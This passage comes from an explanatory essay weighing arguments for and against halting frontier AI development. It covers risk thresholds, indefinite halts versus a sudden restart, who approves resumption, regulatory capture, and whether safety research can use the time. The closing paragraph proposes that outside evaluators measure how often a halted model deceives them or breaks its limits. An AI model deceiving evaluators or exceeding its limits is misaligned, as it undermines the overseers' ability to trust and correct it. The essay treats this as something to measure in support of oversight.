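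Carlsmith concludes that if a halt worked perfectly, a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, would probably be worthwhile. But he criticises campaigners who would halt AI for a risk of 1 percent or less, or would demand something like a formal proof before lifting a halt. A small risk can justify a halt only if the halt removes most of it. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends pausing at a risk of 5 percent, despite the preventable deaths over the next five years. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, about 3.7 percent of people would die in that time, so a five-year halt would help people alive today only if it cut the risk from 5 percent to below about 1.4 percent.

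These calculations all concern superintelligence as a whole, but a halt rule can be much narrower. A company barred from releasing a model with dangerous virology skills could still sell one that reads medical scans. The halt would then forfeit only the benefits that nothing else could provide. Those may be small, or very large if the useful and dangerous abilities are inseparable. Carlsmith hopes that narrower or less independent systems could provide many of the benefits, but he suspects that relying on them would sacrifice more than their supporters expect. To judge a particular halt, we would need to know which treatments or other benefits depend on the halted ability and how quickly safety work is lowering the risk.

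### Halts that never end, or end in a jump

A halt that would be worthwhile for five years could be a disaster if it lasted for ever, and the blogger wolajacy thinks it would. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that only two forces drive AI forward, the steady improvement of computer chips and a huge increase in investment. Investors lose confidence easily, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", and restarting would be difficult once the momentum had gone. Because wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, the post concludes that developers should continue now.

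Governments could also keep the halt in place indefinitely. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett, who opposed shifting the burden of proof, saw a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban. He compared it with the bans on human cloning and heritable human gene editing, which governments may never lift.

Both versions of the objection depend on later generations being unable or unwilling to start again. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this hard to believe. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from failing to stop dangerous AI.

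Grace is more convincing about "for ever". Even wolajacy agrees that chips would keep improving without the investment boom, so a winter would slow AI but not end it. Cloning is also a poor comparison, because no country expects to lose a war or fall into poverty for lack of cloned people, whereas governments and companies would have strong reasons to resume AI development. But her reply is weaker against a halt of 20 or 30 years. That might be far too long on some of the estimates above, and a political system could sustain it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

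Other critics fear a sudden restart. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky, who later led the revision of Anthropic's policy, warned that governments might ban large training runs but let companies go on buying chips and improving their methods. When the ban ended, or someone found a way round it, AI might advance much faster than it would have without a ban, and in a more intense international race. If methods improved at the rate Carlsmith cites and the stock of chips doubled every year, then after two years methods would be eight times as efficient and there would be four times as many chips. Developers could suddenly train models with the equivalent of 32 times as much computing power. Without the halt, they would have reached the same point in small steps and could have learned from each.

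In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it would be a "blunder" to halt and then resume in a worse position. He sees more promise in pacing, because the speed could depend on how well society was coping.

The fears of a winter and of a jump partly conflict. Companies will not build up a large stock of new chips if investors leave, and continued chip buying would be a sign that investors expect AI to resume. A halt could still cause a small jump followed by a long slump, because the existing data centres would remain. Company spending on chips and research during the first long halt would show which danger is greater.

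A halt rule can reduce the jump by having developers resume in steps. Carlsmith expects a good system to restrain developers at every new level of ability, with standards they can meet, instead of imposing one long pause after which the race resumes. A developer that had missed two years of progress would have to show that its safeguards worked for a slightly stronger model, and then for the next. Resuming in steps would do less to prevent a jump if the halt ended because a government had changed its mind or rivals had stopped complying.

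### Who approves the next step

Whoever decides when a halt ends could use that power to favour friends, shut out competitors or take control of AI. Carlsmith worries about this more than about any other way a halt could do harm. He distinguishes red-lighting, which means stopping further progress, from green-lighting, which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. To red-light, a regulator needs to know little more than who is training what, but to green-light, it has to examine new models closely. A halt rule requires green-lighting because the halt ends on evidence of safety.

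The objection is strongest if whoever approves AI must also control it, but within one country the two roles can be separate. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise review each company's safety case and keep its secrets confidential while the companies continue to compete. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could make this work, although regulators can be captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they oversee.

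Rival states have no neutral regulator. Suppose an American company has to submit its safety case to an international agency, and some of the agency's staff are Chinese or secretly work for China. The safety case may reveal how the company trains its models. The US government would have to assume that this information would reach China, where a hidden project could use it. China would have the same suspicions about American officials.

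The two countries could share all their methods, but the leading country would lose its advantage, and its security services would probably refuse. They could also forbid any further progress, which would turn the halt rule into something close to a ban. Or they could merge their work into one international project, somewhat like the single laboratory that Miotti proposed. Finally, one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Merger and domination would both put enormous power in a few hands. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about domination, even by a democracy.

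Power could also become concentrated without a halt. In January 2026, according to Axios, Amodei listed AI companies among the main risks because they control large data centres, have the most expertise and can influence many millions of users. If progress continues at full speed, one company or government might gain the same dominance with no agency to restrain it. Carlsmith therefore thinks a halt could increase or reduce the concentration of power. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing their decisions and giving them powers that expire unless renewed. A halt rule would need to handle expiry carefully, because every halt would end if the legislature failed to renew the agency's powers.

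A more familiar worry is that the largest developers want rules that protect them from competition. Olson reported that critics had little trust in the four developers that had endorsed the slowdown. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the push for regulation as "regulatory capture", and he and the investor Bill Gurley warned that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought Amodei was sincere but noted that the proposals would also be good for his business. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also allowed that the calls for pacing might be sincere but thought more time would benefit the leading companies strategically.

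Whether a halt protects the leading companies depends on how the rule works. A rule with a capability threshold stops the most advanced company first, while a company two years behind can continue until it reaches the same level. If the leader cannot build the safeguard, its competitors catch up. The leaders gain if everyone must stop at once, or if meeting the rule is so expensive that only they can afford it. A safety case that costs $50 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Exempting weak models solves most of this problem, since few small companies can afford to train frontier models.

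The leaders would also gain if they could influence their evaluators. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and use the companies' models for free. He also reports that industry sceptics object to METR as an evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A regulator could choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on all developers. After a few years, the regulator's record would help to show whether it had been captured. If it had never halted a large company's model, or had often rejected newcomers whose evidence was as good as the large companies', it probably had been.

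### Whether anyone can use the time

A halt that avoided all these problems would still achieve little if nobody knew how to use the time. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 for this reason. He compares studying alignment in that year's models, which could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection depends on the premise that safety research needs models similar to the ones it is meant to make safe. He thinks today's models are similar enough, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

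Mati, who supported the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, conceded in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* that a six-month pause by only a few companies would probably have done harm. But Mati wanted humanity to get better at coordinating a pause when it needed one, and at forecasting and monitoring the risks. Governments do not need a dangerous model to train inspectors, write emergency rules or establish independent evaluators. Carlsmith makes a similar case for "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be necessary.

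Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned much less from a six-month pause in 2023 than they could now, but a pause then might have led to independent evaluators being set up sooner. When the leading companies asked for a slowdown in 2026, Olson reported that it would be hard to find evaluators whom everyone accepted as independent, and some people with connections in Washington were only then thinking of setting up their own organisations. Still, six months is a short time in which to build such institutions, and governments could have started without a pause.

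Supporters of an immediate slowdown also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland does not believe that developers, even with AI to help them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can solve the problem at their present level of intelligence, so they would use a halt to make some people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. Carlsmith expects this enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. Copying brains into computers might produce faster researchers, but fewer than 500 people work directly on the technique, and he thinks it is a long way off.

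Carlsmith would mainly use the time to have AI systems do alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. For that to work, researchers would still need capable models and a lot of computing power during a halt. Banning all work with such models would therefore waste much of the time gained, but allowing anything described as safety research would leave the loophole that Larsen and Dean wanted to close. A reasonable compromise would let researchers study a halted model in a secure facility but not use it to build a stronger one.

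Developers could measure how well they are using the time. A company could stop improving a model's abilities, work only on its safety for six months, and have outside evaluators run new tests each month to record how often the model deceives them or breaks its limits. The evaluators would then check whether the same methods worked on a somewhat stronger model. Steadily falling failures and methods that still worked on the stronger model would support Amodei's claim that a year or two could make a large difference. If failures hardly fell, or returned as soon as the model became more capable, a short halt would improve safety very little, and people would have to choose between a much longer halt and accepting most of the risk.
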